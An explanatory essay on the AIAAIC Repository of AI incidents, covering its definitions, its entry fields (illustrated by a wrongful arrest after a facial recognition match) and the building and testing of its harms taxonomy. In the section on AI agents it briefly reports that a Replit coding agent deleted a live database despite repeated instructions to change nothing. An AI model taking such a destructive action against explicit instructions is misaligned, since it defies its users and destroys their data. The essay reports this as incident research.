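# How the AIAAIC Repository defines, classifies and describes AI incidents and their harms

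## What does the AIAAIC Repository count as an incident or a controversy?

The AIAAIC Repository is a free public record of incidents and disputes involving artificial intelligence, algorithms and automation. AIAAIC stands for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies, and is the name of both the repository and the initiative behind it. Charlie Pownall founded it in 2019. According to *AIAAIC Repository*, a catalogue page of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), it began in June of that year as a private, professional project on the reputational risks of AI and later became an open, public-interest resource. The OECD is an intergovernmental body that also runs its own incident monitor. Researchers, teachers, journalists and policymakers use the repository, which is available as a website and a spreadsheet. An entry is any single record in the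 repository.

*Getting to grips with AI black boxes* (Influence, 2021), an article for public relations professionals, reported in August 2021 that the collection held more than 700 "negative events since 2012". Turri and Dzombak's poster *Why We Need to Know More* (2022) reported over 850 entries. Agarwal and Nene's *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counted 905 incidents on 5 May 2024, and their *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) gave 1,009 incidents and 411 issues for September 2024. The newest total, over 2,000 real-world incidents, comes from *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026). *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) used data as of 8 September 2026 and counted 2,872 incidents from 2016 onwards, but that figure combines the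 repository with the AI Incident Database (AIID), a separate public database that the Responsible AI Collaborative runs.

These totals are rough. In July 2024, *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024), co-written by Pownall, reported more than 1,500 incidents and issues, more than the two September figures combined. Entry numbers are no better as a guide. They had already reached 1449 in May 2024, when Agarwal and Nene found 905 incidents, so many numbers must have been skipped or given to entries other than incidents.

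### The definition of an incident

In May 2024 AIAAIC's website defined an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event (or 'trigger') that becomes public". The event also had to take the form of a disruption, a loss, an emergency or a crisis. Agarwal and Nene quoted this wording, and *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* still used it in 2025.

The first condition is that the event must be sudden. This excludes harm that builds up slowly, such as a user's growing dependence on a chatbot, at least until it leads to a sudden event. The second is that the event must become public. The phrase "known or unknown" seems to cover events that insiders had hidden or not noticed before they became public. The four forms an event can take are broad, because the definition doesn't specify whose loss or crisis counts, so a week of bad press for a company would qualify.

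The May 2024 wording does not mention harm. One of the entries that Agarwal and Nene took from the repository that month has the headline "ChatGPT 'goes crazy', speaks gibberish". This was a public disruption, but it is hard to name a victim. A definition like this makes sense for a project that began with reputational risk. It also resembles the language of crisis management, though that may only reflect a shared professional vocabulary. The British standard BS 11200, as quoted in EPC Resilience's *How Do Incidents and Crises Differ?*, describes an incident as an adverse event that might cause "disruption, loss or an emergency".

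AIAAIC has since added harm to its definition. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 version of AIAAIC's "Classifications and Definitions" page, accessed on 28 June 2026. In that version, the event must still be sudden and public and take one of the four forms, but it must also be one that "causes or potentially causes harm". The taxonomy of harms that AIAAIC published in 2024 may explain the addition. The change probably excludes very little, because potential harm is enough and it is hard to imagine an emergency or a crisis that couldn't harm anyone.

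### Controversies, issues, systems and datasets

A controversy is a public dispute or backlash over a system, or over the way an organisation governs it, and it need not follow from a single event. "OpenAI scrapes YouTube to train GPT-4", another headline from the spring of 2024, fits this description better than the definition of an incident, because people objected to a practice once they learned of it, rather than to a breakdown on a particular day.

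AIAAIC's later material uses "issue" instead of "controversy" for entries that are not incidents. The switch was gradual and never completed. The 2021 article in Influence has "incidents and controversies", and so does the front page of AIAAIC's own spreadsheet in a copy from July 2024. That month, Abercrombie and colleagues wrote of "incidents and issues", and by September Agarwal and Nene could count the issues separately. The OECD's catalogue page uses both pairs, and the C in AIAAIC still stands for "controversies". "Issue" is the broader word in ordinary English, since a concern can be an issue before anybody argues about it. It is also an awkward choice, because every entry, including incidents, has a field called "issues" for the concerns it raises, such as bias or privacy.

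Some entries describe systems or datasets rather than events. The data journalist Jeremy Singer-Vine wrote in *AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies initiative*, a notice on beSpacific, that the repository also covers "related systems", such as the language model GPT-4, and datasets, such as Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of photographs for face recognition. The word "related" suggests that they are included because one model or dataset can be involved in many separate events, which makes it convenient to have a page for it. The total number of entries is therefore not the number of events.

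### What gets in

The repository covers anything "driven by and relating to AI, algorithms, and automation". Going beyond AI is useful in practice because an outsider often cannot tell whether a welfare agency's software uses machine learning or a fixed formula, and a person who loses a benefit has the same complaint either way.

Critics object to the phrase "relating to". In their schema paper, Agarwal and Nene single out entries on smog from gas turbines at an xAI data centre and industrial waste from a Microsoft data centre. They argue that neither is the outcome of an AI application, so neither belongs in a list of AI incidents. Abercrombie and colleagues take a broader view, counting the strain that data centres put on local energy and water among the harms of AI. AIAAIC's view is natural for someone who lives beside the turbines, but an engineer studying how AI systems fail will have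 to exclude these entries.

Anyone may propose an entry. AIAAIC's form *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy* requires a real name, an email address, and a short account of what happened, when it happened or escalated, where it began and spread, and its "actual or potential" impact. Submitters must also link to "high quality, trusted" coverage, which may be news, commentary, research, investigations or audits. AIAAIC reviews each submission against the criteria in its user guide. Agarwal and Nene tried the process by submitting one incident to AIAAIC and another to the AIID. They found the two processes similar, since both are voluntary and offer no reward for reporting.

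According to the form, cases are "of particular interest" to AIAAIC if they involve demonstrable harm, or if real or perceived opacity helped cause a controversy or backlash. AIAAIC prefers such cases but does not require entries to meet either description. The interest in opacity comes from AIAAIC's original aim. The article in Influence presents AIAAIC as a campaign for openness about automated systems, and argues that outsiders tend to learn how these systems work only when they backfire or are exposed by a leak, a hacker, a freedom-of-information request or a lawsuit. On that view, the exposure of a system is worth recording in itself.

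### How other definitions differ

The AIID defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system was involved. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) explains that the database records publicly documented allegations and does not rule on every claim of fact. An event must therefore involve harm or near harm to count as an incident, but the harm or near harm need only be alleged.

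The OECD distinguishes AI incidents from AI hazards. An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human rights or of laws that protect basic rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. If the harm has not happened but plausibly could, the event is a hazard.

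The European Union's AI Act has a narrower term, "serious incident". It covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law on fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The term also has a different purpose, because a serious incident creates a legal duty to report within two days for the infrastructure cases, ten for a death and fifteen for the rest. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that providers of high-risk systems must report to the authorities, not to the public.

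Two invented cases show the differences. In the first, a hospital's triage software ranks a patient too low and the patient dies. The hospital finds the fault and settles confidentially with the family, and the case never becomes public. In the second, a city announces that it will score welfare claimants for fraud risk. Protests follow, and the council drops the plan before the software scores anyone.

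| Definition | The hushed-up death | The abandoned scoring plan |
|---|---|---|
| AIAAIC (2025 wording) | Not an incident | A controversy or issue, arguably an incident |
| AIID | An incident once someone alleges it | Not an incident |
| OECD | An incident | A hazard, if harm was plausible |
| EU AI Act | A serious incident, if the Act covers the software | Nothing to report |

Only AIAAIC's definition excludes the death, but this is a less serious flaw than it looks, because the other two public databases would miss the death in practice. The AIID indexes public documents, and the OECD's monitor gathers news reports. Only the EU's rules could bring the death to light, and then only to a regulator.

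AIAAIC does differ from the others in how it treats the scoring plan. It would list the plan whether or not harm was near, because the outcry is enough for a controversy. Whether the plan is also an incident depends on how one reads "sudden" and "crisis". It is hard to count as an incident under the AIID's definition because nobody came close to being harmed, though the AIID has a separate category, also called "issue", for reports that fall short of an incident. Sidhu and colleagues list this boundary among the field's open problems, with no agreement on whether events with unrealised harm should count or on where a near miss ends and an incident begins.

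### Publicity as a test

The best argument for a scope like AIAAIC's is that almost nobody else will report these cases. Abercrombie and colleagues observe that without laws or reporting standards, organisations that build and deploy these systems have little reason to admit harm, since doing so exposes them to legal and financial trouble. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents from AIAAIC and two other databases with the filings that companies must make to the US securities regulator, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. A volunteer can also readily check whether a newspaper covered a dispute, while a court may take years to decide whether a model trained on other people's pictures harmed them. A repository that waited for such decisions would leave out the disputes in which people work out what should count as harm.

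The objection is that such a record measures what the press noticed, not how often things go wrong. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains this with a funnel of six filters. Someone must be able to detect the harm, someone must recognise it as a failure of AI, a record of it must survive, the record must reach a person who will report it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fall within the database's scope. The biases at these stages multiply. Nobody knows the real pass rates, but suppose that one kind of harm has a 90% chance of passing each filter and another has a 50% chance. About 53% of the first kind and under 2% of the second will reach the database, so two equally common harms will differ more than thirtyfold in the count. AIAAIC's broad scope loosens only the sixth filter.

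The repository's figures show this skew. Of the 905 incidents that Agarwal and Nene examined, 424 concerned the United States alone, against 53 for China and 21 for India. The largest sector was media, entertainment, sport and the arts, at 21%, while Agarwal and Nene found critical services such as telecoms and electricity supply under-represented. AI probably does not go wrong twenty times as often in America as in India. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) studied 1,331 incidents involving children, drawn from AIAAIC, the AIID and the OECD, and gives two causes for the skew. The sources are mostly in English, and incident records capture acute and alarming events more often than slow harms like emotional dependence.

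Adding a harm test would not remove this bias, since the AIID has one and is biased in the same way. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that the AIID's incidents come almost entirely from English-language media, which favour surprising and controversial stories. The paper therefore compared similar cases that did and did not draw a response, and made no claims about AI incidents in general.

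## What does the repository record about each entry, and how well does that serve researchers?

Each entry has one row in AIAAIC's spreadsheet and a page on the website with a longer account and links to the coverage. The columns have changed over the years, and their fullest definitions are in the appendix to *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of privacy and ethics incidents that used the repository in late 2024.

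The wrongful arrest of Randal Reid shows how the columns work. In November 2022, officers near Atlanta, Georgia, arrested Reid, a 28-year-old Black man, on warrants from Louisiana. According to the AI Incident Database's *Randal Quran Reid*, he had reportedly never been to Louisiana. The sheriff's office in Jefferson Parish was investigating thefts of luxury purses, and a detective there had relied on an incorrect match from Clearview AI's facial recognition software. Nobody had gathered other evidence, and the legal documents did not mention the software. Brodkin, in *Black Man Wrongfully Jailed for a Week After Face Recognition Error*, reported that Reid's lawyer complained that police had not checked his height, weight or the mole on his face.

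Reid spent six days in jail before the authorities withdrew the warrants. He sued, and *AI facial recognition tech leads to wave of lawsuits from Black plaintiffs* (Thanawala, 2023) described his case as one of several. The sheriff's office agreed in May 2025 to pay $200,000, according to *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* (Biometric Update).

The right-hand column of the table is an illustration. It applies AIAAIC's definitions to these accounts and does not copy an AIAAIC entry.

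| Field | What it records | Reid's arrest |
|---|---|---|
| AIAAIC ID | A label such as AIAAIC1449 | Assigned by AIAAIC |
| Headline | A short title | Man wrongly jailed after facial recognition match |
| Type | System, incident, issue or data | Incident |
| Released | The year the system or dataset launched | The year Clearview AI launched its software |
| Occurred | The year the event happened or first happened | 2022 |
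| Country | Where the system or event comes from, or where it mainly has effect | USA |
| Sector | The industry that the system (or an attack on it) mainly targets | Police |
| Deployer | Whoever runs the system day to day, or the platform that carries it | Jefferson Parish Sheriff's Office |
| Developer | Whoever designs, builds, provides or commissions the system | Clearview AI |
| System name | The product or dataset | Clearview AI |
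| Technology | The type of technology | Facial recognition |
| Purpose | The aim of the system | Identify suspects |
| Media trigger | What set off the public incident or issue | A local newspaper's report |
| Issues | Concerns about the system, its governance or third parties | Bias, accountability |
| Transparency | How open the system and its use are | Legal documents left out the software |
| Harms | Actual negative impacts | Six days in jail |

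### Reading the columns

In the Reid case the developer and the deployer are easy to tell apart, because a company made the software and a sheriff's office used it. AIAAIC defines both terms more broadly than everyday usage does. A company that adapts someone else's general-purpose model for a particular job counts as a developer. A deployer can be a platform on which the system is merely "hosted or being carried", so a social network may appear as the deployer of a deepfake that one of its users made. Ranking companies by how often they appear in this column therefore partly measures where people post content.

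A system's technology is the kind of system it is, such as facial recognition, while its purpose is what someone wants it to do. The repository has entries on facial recognition at Ryanair, which used it to verify customers, at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, where it led to innocent shoppers being accused of theft, and at the Spanish firm Plastic Forte, which was fined for monitoring its employees. A search by technology should find all of these entries. A trade union that only wants cases about workers should be able to separate them by searching by purpose.

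An issue in this column is a concern, while a harm is damage that has happened, so a count of privacy issues is not a count of privacy harms. For example, Microsoft designed its Recall feature to take constant screenshots so that users could find things again. This raised a privacy issue, and a UK watchdog looked into it before the feature had hurt anyone. Reid's case involved both a concern about biased or careless policing and a harm, because he was jailed.

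The "occurred" column gives the year in which an incident happened, or first happened, although AIAAIC's definition of an incident also requires the event to become public. If a company kept a practice secret for three years, the repository lists it under the year the practice began. Researchers who want to know when the public found out will have to read the sources.

The country column covers both a system's origin and the place where it has effect. For an entry on Poland's investigation of ChatGPT, the definition would allow "USA", "Poland" or both. A cell can also hold several values. In May 2024 Agarwal and Nene found 26 incidents under "USA; Global", in addition to those under "USA" alone. A filter for exactly "USA" would miss those 26.

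### Changes to the columns

Earlier versions of the repository called the deployer the "operator". The EU's AI Act also uses "deployer", and AIAAIC's definition of a developer closely follows the Act's definition of a provider, so AIAAIC may have changed the term to match the law. Abercrombie and colleagues still used both words in 2024.

Transparency was a column in both of Agarwal and Nene's 2024 lists, but the late-2024 appendix does not define it. AIAAIC may have dropped the column, or the appendix may be incomplete. In Agarwal and Nene's own proposed schema, transparency covers how clear and accessible a system is and whether people can challenge it. By that definition, the failure to mention Clearview AI in the legal documents is a transparency problem whether or not the match was right.

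The harm columns changed the most. In 2024 they separated external harms (to individuals, society or the environment) from internal harms (strategic or reputational, operational, financial, or legal). Internal harms appear to be those suffered by the organisation behind the system. Reid's time in jail would then be an external harm, and the $200,000 settlement an internal, financial one. That fits AIAAIC's origins, but it is strange to list a payment to the victim as harm to the party that paid. The late-2024 definitions have a single field for harms, which the system may cause directly or indirectly.

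For part of this period, most visitors could not see the harm data. In July 2024, AIAAIC reserved "impact data" for premium members, according to the front page of its spreadsheet. It described this access as free, so visitors may have had to join but not pay. Agarwal and Nene noted the same restriction in both their papers.

### What researchers had to code for themselves

In the best-known early use of the entries, Raji and colleagues (2022) reviewed 283 incidents and built a taxonomy of how AI systems fail. Abercrombie and colleagues report that these incidents came from AIAAIC. The repository had no column for how a system failed, so Raji and colleagues had to work that out from the descriptions and the coverage. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* describes a similar review by Lee and colleagues, who used 321 publicly reported incidents to work out which privacy risks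 AI creates or makes worse.

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* defined privacy incidents by Lee's 12 privacy risks and ethical incidents by 11 ethical principles. The team chose AIAAIC because they judged it the largest and most current collection and because it contained most of the incidents in the AIID and the OECD's monitor. On 23 September 2024 they downloaded 622 reports of events from 2023 and 2024. They kept the 210 that AIAAIC had labelled with privacy or ethics issues, removed duplicates, and added new reports each week until 1 November. After screening, 202 remained. Two researchers then read the reports line by line, coded them separately and met each week to settle disagreements.

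The study coded the kind of incident, its cause, the entity responsible, who first disclosed it, what followed and the year it became public. AIAAIC's columns cover some of this, but they name the developer and deployer without recording which was responsible. The study held the company that developed the AI responsible in 67 cases, malicious individuals in 51, an organisation that had adopted the AI in 38 and a government body that had adopted it in 20. The most common cause was a lack of informed consent and transparency, in 81 cases. Only 25 cases had a technical cause such as a malfunction or bias.

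Reid's arrest happened too early to be in the sample, but it shows why such coding is hard. One cause was technical, because the software produced a false match. Another was human, because the detective trusted it. The office also apparently had no safeguard to stop an unchecked match from leading to a warrant. A coder could justify recording any or all of these causes. By contrast, a coder can quickly copy "Clearview AI" and "Jefferson Parish Sheriff's Office" from a news story, and those entries will rarely be disputed.

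However, the researchers found a cause in all but 15 of the 202 cases and a responsible entity in all but 18. AIAAIC therefore has most of the material needed to answer questions about organisations and people, but lacks columns for it. Technical questions are harder to answer, and *From Incidents to Insights* cites several critics who found that media reports lack the detail developers would need to avoid repeating a mistake.

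The issue labels did less well in the study. Of 20 random reports without a privacy or ethics label, 12 fitted the study's definitions anyway. If that sample is typical, about 250 of the 412 reports the study set aside also qualified, which is more than it analysed. Because the sample is small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 160 to 320. The study's definitions may also be broader than AIAAIC's, so these are not necessarily labelling errors. The 20 reports showed no new patterns, and the study concluded that it had enough material. This is a fair defence of its list of incident types, but a weaker defence of its percentages, which describe only the entries that carried a label.

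### Is the structure good enough?

Agarwal and Nene propose a standard schema with 26 public fields. By their count, AIAAIC lacks eight of them: a summary, the affected parties, the version of the application, the severity of the incident, its causes, and separate fields for harm to property, to mental health and to human rights. Their claim that it lacks a summary is doubtful, since their other paper lists a description among AIAAIC's fields and the website has a page of text for an entry. The lack of fields for causes and affected parties is a real gap. Reid's row has fields for the sheriff's office and Clearview AI, but Reid's name appears only if an editor puts it in the headline.

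In the same table, the AIID has only seven of the 26 fields, while AIAAIC has 18. Only premium members could open five of AIAAIC's fields, all of them on harm, but the other 13 are still nearly twice the AIID's total. Yet *From Incidents to Insights* used the AIID alone, calling its data "most suitably structured for analysis" and otherwise representative of the core data in both databases.

These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because the studies needed different information from a database. *From Incidents to Insights* examined how companies and others respond after harm. The AIID supports this work with a field for the people harmed, a separate table that links 4,743 reports to 962 incidents, and a tag for reports in which a developer or deployer acknowledges what happened. AIAAIC has no equivalent columns. AIAAIC is better for finding every case in education, or every use of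 facial recognition in one country.

Users of the AIID also had to do coding themselves. The study's researchers had to clean the developer and deployer names and invent their own categories of harmed groups, such as users, employees and members of the public. The database also contains duplicates. The AI Incident Database's *Jefferson Parish Sheriff’s Office* page, which lists incidents in which that office was the deployer, has two separate records for what is evidently Reid's arrest.

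Combining the databases is harder than using either alone. Agarwal and Nene found only six fields in common: identifier, title, description, date, deployer and developer. The identifiers do not correspond, so a researcher has to match events by title and date. The databases also overlap, since AIAAIC had submitted 25 of the AIID's incidents by May 2024. Agarwal and Nene could count these because the AIID names its submitters. AIAAIC does not name its own, so nobody outside it can check whether a handful of people supply most of its entries, as a handful do for the AIID.

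A newer complaint concerns AI agents, systems that act through software tools with authority delegated by a person. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events involving agents. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after repeated instructions to change nothing. To learn from this, an engineer needs to know what access the agent had, how freely it could act and whether a safeguard failed. In a comparison of several databases, the paper marks AIAAIC's coverage of these details "not explicit", meaning that an entry may mention them in prose but the core columns do not require them. The OECD's monitor gets the same mark, and the AIID gets "partial".

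That is accurate, but it would be an unfair criticism of AIAAIC, which covers deepfakes, disputes over training data and audits of biased output, all of which the registry excludes. Fake images, voices and impersonations alone made up 78 of the 202 cases in *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* Reid's arrest would not qualify for the registry either, because the software was neither generative nor a robot. Even with a narrow scope and a curator, Kumar and colleagues left tool privileges, financial losses and the performance of safeguards out of their main analysis because too few sources reported them, so most of the cells would stay empty if AIAAIC added the same columns.

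Which details an entry needs also depends on who reads it. According to *From Incidents to Insights*, the AIID's main intended users are product managers, risk officers and engineers at companies. AIAAIC presents itself as a public-interest initiative, and Abercrombie and colleagues want its classifications to make sense to the general public, journalists and campaigners. These readers usually start with a place, a product or a part of life, such as schools or policing, and AIAAIC has columns for those. They have little use for a version number, and a severity score might mislead them because it would depend on someone's judgment of whether, for example, six days in jail is worse than a leaked medical record.

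The repository's aim of serving the public does not justify all of its gaps. A campaigner for people wrongly arrested by the police would want to search by who was harmed and what happened to the case afterwards, and a volunteer could often fill in both from the news. The aim justifies the premium restriction least, because members of the public using the free spreadsheet in the summer of 2024 could look up who made a system and who used it, but not what harm it had done.

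## Why was a harms taxonomy made, and how was it built and tested?

Until 2024, the repository sorted harm mainly by who suffered it. In July of that year, AIAAIC published a much more detailed taxonomy that a volunteer working group had spent about a year developing. It has nine types of harm, divided into 69 specific harms.

The group started afresh because its old classification was becoming hard to manage and generative AI had brought new kinds of harm, according to the paper by Abercrombie and colleagues that presents the scheme. The old classification would, for example, have put an actor whose cloned voice was used in an advert under harm to individuals, along with a pedestrian hit by a driverless car. The group also found existing taxonomies narrow or unclear, and thought they served practitioners and governments more than the public. The comparison of taxonomies in *A Closer Look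 at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* supports this last point. It describes the audience for AIAAIC's taxonomy as broad, "including the general public", while the others mostly address researchers, developers, auditors and policymakers.

The group classified harms and left out risks and causes. It wanted categories that many kinds of reader could understand and that did not depend on a particular technology. *Risks vs. Harms* (Pownall and Kanayama, 2025) added the political argument that talk of risk lets companies treat damage that has already happened as speculative. The paper also criticises other taxonomies for blurring the line between the two. One from Microsoft, for example, lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, though a missing fail-safe harms nobody until something goes wrong. The criticism is fair, but AIAAIC's own taxonomy doesn't exclude risk entirely. Annotators can mark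 a harm as "potential" if the sources suggest that it is reasonably likely, which is close to what most people mean by a risk.

### Aims and intended users

The group wanted a taxonomy that was human-centred, clear, practical, comprehensive, inclusive, extensible and machine-readable. "Human-centred" covers both the readers, who need not be experts, and the volunteers who do the work. "Extensible" means people can add new harms without rebuilding the taxonomy. Abercrombie and colleagues expect most additions to be specific harms rather than new types. "Machine-readable" means software can process the categories directly.

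Some of these aims conflict. A comprehensive list is long, and 69 harms with overlapping definitions are a lot for a newcomer to take in. Extending the list also makes it harder to compare years, because a harm added in 2026 will seem not to have existed in 2024 unless somebody recodes the old entries. Abercrombie and colleagues accept that comparisons will be harder. They argue that a classification of harms from new technology has to be flexible, whereas stability suits the naming of plants and animals.

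The taxonomy is intended for many kinds of users. A journalist could use structured data on harms to persuade an editor that a case is part of a pattern. A campaign group could look for the same harm in several countries, which is difficult for organisations that have no database of their own. Governments could build the categories into complaint forms so that citizens can report harm in consistent and familiar terms. A regulator could pick out the violations within its remit. A risk manager at a small company could work through the list when preparing the fundamental rights impact assessment that the EU's AI Act requires of some deployers.

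The risk manager needs only the list and its definitions, which AIAAIC has published, but the journalist and the campaign group need a large set of incidents that somebody has already coded. Such a set takes more work to produce.

### The working group

AIAAIC issued an open call for volunteers in June 2023, and at least 25 people joined. They came from several countries and included journalists, lawyers, sociologists, computer scientists and user experience specialists. The paper has 16 authors, who thanked 22 other people for their input.

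The group made decisions by rough consensus. Internet standards bodies use this term to mean that a group moves on once it has dealt with the serious objections, even if not everyone agrees. This suits volunteers, who come and go, though it tends to favour those who attend most often.

The group surveyed about 50 users, then reviewed other taxonomies and human rights charters. The charters clearly influenced the taxonomy. For example, one specific harm is the loss of the right to take part in free elections "at reasonable intervals by secret ballot", a phrase that also appears in the first protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights.

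Abercrombie and colleagues call their approach "outside-in" because AIAAIC first collected a large number of reported events and then built categories to fit them. This keeps the categories close to real cases, but it also carries over gaps in press coverage, since categories can't be based on harms that reporters never notice. The charters and the other taxonomies gave the group a partial check on these gaps.

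The paper compares AIAAIC's taxonomy with eight others, including those of the OECD, Microsoft and Sony. Only AIAAIC's covers all nine harm types, but this is less impressive because the nine types are its own. A comparison that used the OECD's categories would presumably favour the OECD. The comparison still shows what AIAAIC includes that most of the others leave out. Few of the other eight cover environmental harm, and only three cover autonomy, which includes control over one's identity and creative work.

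Outside experts then commented on the draft, and the group tested it on real entries.

The project took no money from companies or governments. Abercrombie and colleagues cite research suggesting that funding from large technology companies can bias a project towards favourable findings. They also contrast their volunteers with the gig workers whom technology companies have hired to label harmful content, often on exploitative terms. Without such funding, the project depends on its volunteers' spare time. The taxonomy took dozens of people and hundreds of hours, and its developers acknowledge that this may not be sustainable.

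### The annotation tests

From February to April 2024, the group ran nine rounds of tests on 39 incidents from the repository. Members read the sources for each incident and selected as many harms as they found from drop-down menus, which also showed the definitions. The group built an open-source tool that drew a diagram of everyone's answers for each incident and calculated how far members agreed. Each week, the group discussed the differences and adjusted the definitions.

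The rounds produced over 1,000 annotations, or about 26 per incident, though not necessarily from 26 different people. In the data that *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) later used, each annotation links one harm to one affected group, so an annotator who saw three harms in an incident would produce at least three annotations.

Thirty-nine incidents were under 3% of the repository's 1,500 or more entries at the time, but the number is normal for the field. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* lists 41 annotated incidents for one taxonomy for the AIID and 35 for a taxonomy of harms from synthetic speech. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University used about 100 for its harm framework. With 69 specific harms and only 39 incidents, though, some of AIAAIC's categories may have had very little testing.

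Vei and colleagues' data also shows that the categories changed during the tests. Their 816 annotations, dated from 14 March to 11 April 2024, contain nine harm types, but not the same nine that AIAAIC published. "Emotional & psychological" and "Psychological" both appear, and environmental harm is missing. Most likely, the group renamed the psychological type partway through and nobody merged the old labels with the new. Whatever the reason, a researcher who pools annotations from different weeks is combining answers based on slightly different categories.

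### Krippendorff's alpha

The tool measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. The simplest measure would be the share of cases on which annotators agree, but people who guess will also agree some of the time. Alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Expected disagreement is how much annotators would disagree if the same answers were shuffled at random among the incidents. Alpha is 1 when annotators agree perfectly, 0 when they agree only as much as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less than that.

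Suppose two annotators each answer the question "Did this incident involve a loss of privacy?" for ten incidents. They both say yes to four and no to another four, and they disagree on the last two. Observed disagreement is 2 out of 10, or 0.2.

The expected disagreement is the chance that two answers drawn at random from all 20 would differ. Ten of the answers are yeses, eight from the shared yeses and two from the split cases, and the other ten are noes. There are 20 × 19 = 380 ways to draw two answers in order. Of these, 10 × 10 give a yes and then a no, and another 10 × 10 give the reverse, so the expected disagreement is 200/380, or about 0.53. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.2/0.53, or about 0.62.

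The result can be very different for a rare harm. Suppose the question is about electronic waste, and the annotators both say no for eight incidents and disagree on two. They still agree 80% of the time. But their 20 answers now include 18 noes and only two yeses, so the expected disagreement is 72/380, or about 0.19, and alpha falls to about −0.06. The annotators never agreed that the harm was present, so their agreement is little evidence that they can identify it consistently. This matters because most of the 69 specific harms will be absent from most incidents.

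Abercrombie and colleagues treat alpha as a performance indicator. They expect the average to rise towards 1 as the taxonomy improves, but probably never to reach it. The text of their paper reports no alpha value for any single round or for all nine together, so readers cannot tell whether agreement was good or whether it improved.

The paper also doesn't explain how the calculation handles several harms in one incident. If one annotator picks privacy loss and discrimination and another picks only privacy loss, they disagree when the tool compares whole answers, but agree on 68 of the 69 harms when it treats each harm as a separate yes/no question. A third method would give partial credit for overlapping answers. To interpret a published alpha, readers would need to know which method produced it.

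Even a rising alpha would be hard to interpret, because the people who took the tests also rewrote the definitions. They may have learned to read the words in the same way without the words becoming any clearer. Later incidents may also have been easier to classify. Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the working group had tested the taxonomy. For a scheme meant for the general public, this is the most serious gap in the evidence. It would be fairly easy to fill by asking a few dozen strangers to classify some of the same 39 incidents using the definitions.

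### Later versions and adoption

Vei and colleagues refer to a version 1.7 of the taxonomy, which suggests that it went through many drafts. The AIAAIC paper appeared in July 2024, and a revised version followed in November. There is no sign of a later edition. In October 2026, *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, by Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, still gave the structure as nine categories and 69 subcategories. Golpayegani and Pandit are good sources on this because both helped to write the AIAAIC paper.

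Golpayegani and colleagues also provide the best evidence on whether the repository has adopted the taxonomy. They visited its classifications page on 22 October 2026 and describe a scheme that covers sectors, technologies, purposes and impacts on "individuals, society, environment, and providers". Those impacts closely resemble the harm columns from before the taxonomy, and they treat the nine harm types as a separate extension of the scheme. More than two years after publication, the taxonomy seems not to have replaced the older categories, although AIAAIC may use it on some entries.

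The aim of machine-readability also looks unmet. Golpayegani and colleagues reviewed several taxonomies that grew out of incident databases, including AIAAIC's, and judged that the AI Vulnerability Database had the advantage because software can read its schema. They also used their own vocabularies to encode two AIAAIC entries, one on Uber's facial recognition checks of drivers and one on a Spanish police system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. This was an obvious chance to use AIAAIC's taxonomy, but their choice wasn't a judgement of its quality, since they were demonstrating their own vocabularies.

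The clearest reuse of the taxonomy is by Vei and colleagues, who used it to rank types of harm by urgency. Four of the five authors had contributed to AIAAIC's project, so the reuse is not independent. They ranked nine groups of people by severity, from artists at the bottom to the general public at the top, and scored each harm type by the groups it affected. Political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, and financial and business harm scored lowest, at 0.51.

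The formula simplifies to the average rank of the affected groups, less one half, divided by nine. A score of 0.85 means an average rank of just over 8 out of 9. Political harm scores highest because it mostly affects groups that the authors ranked near the top. They call their order illustrative and found that swapping neighbouring groups a few times barely changed the results. But across all possible orders, the score for political and economic harm ranges from 0.13 to 0.86, so the ranking of harms depends heavily on how the groups are ordered, which cannot be determined from the annotations.

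Vei and colleagues also report 40 "incidents" in which human rights harms affected vulnerable groups. The nine test rounds covered only 39 incidents, so the 40 must be annotations. An incident counts several times if many people annotated it or if they found many harms in it.

Other researchers have used AIAAIC's incidents without its taxonomy. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) proposes a rival list of 66 harms and maps the harms from more than 1,500 AIAAIC incidents onto it. Its categories are meant to be mutually exclusive, whereas AIAAIC's deliberately overlap. The International AI Safety Report cited AIAAIC's taxonomy, but Pownall and Kanayama, who were trying to clear up the confusion between hazards and harms, say the report described it as a taxonomy of hazards.

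The AI Incident Database (AIID) has not adopted AIAAIC's harms taxonomy either. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the taxonomies it hosts are CSET's, one that covers the goals, methods and failures of AI systems, and those of the MIT AI Risk Repository. The AIID accepts outside taxonomies that are good and complete enough, so AIAAIC's may be missing only because nobody has offered it.

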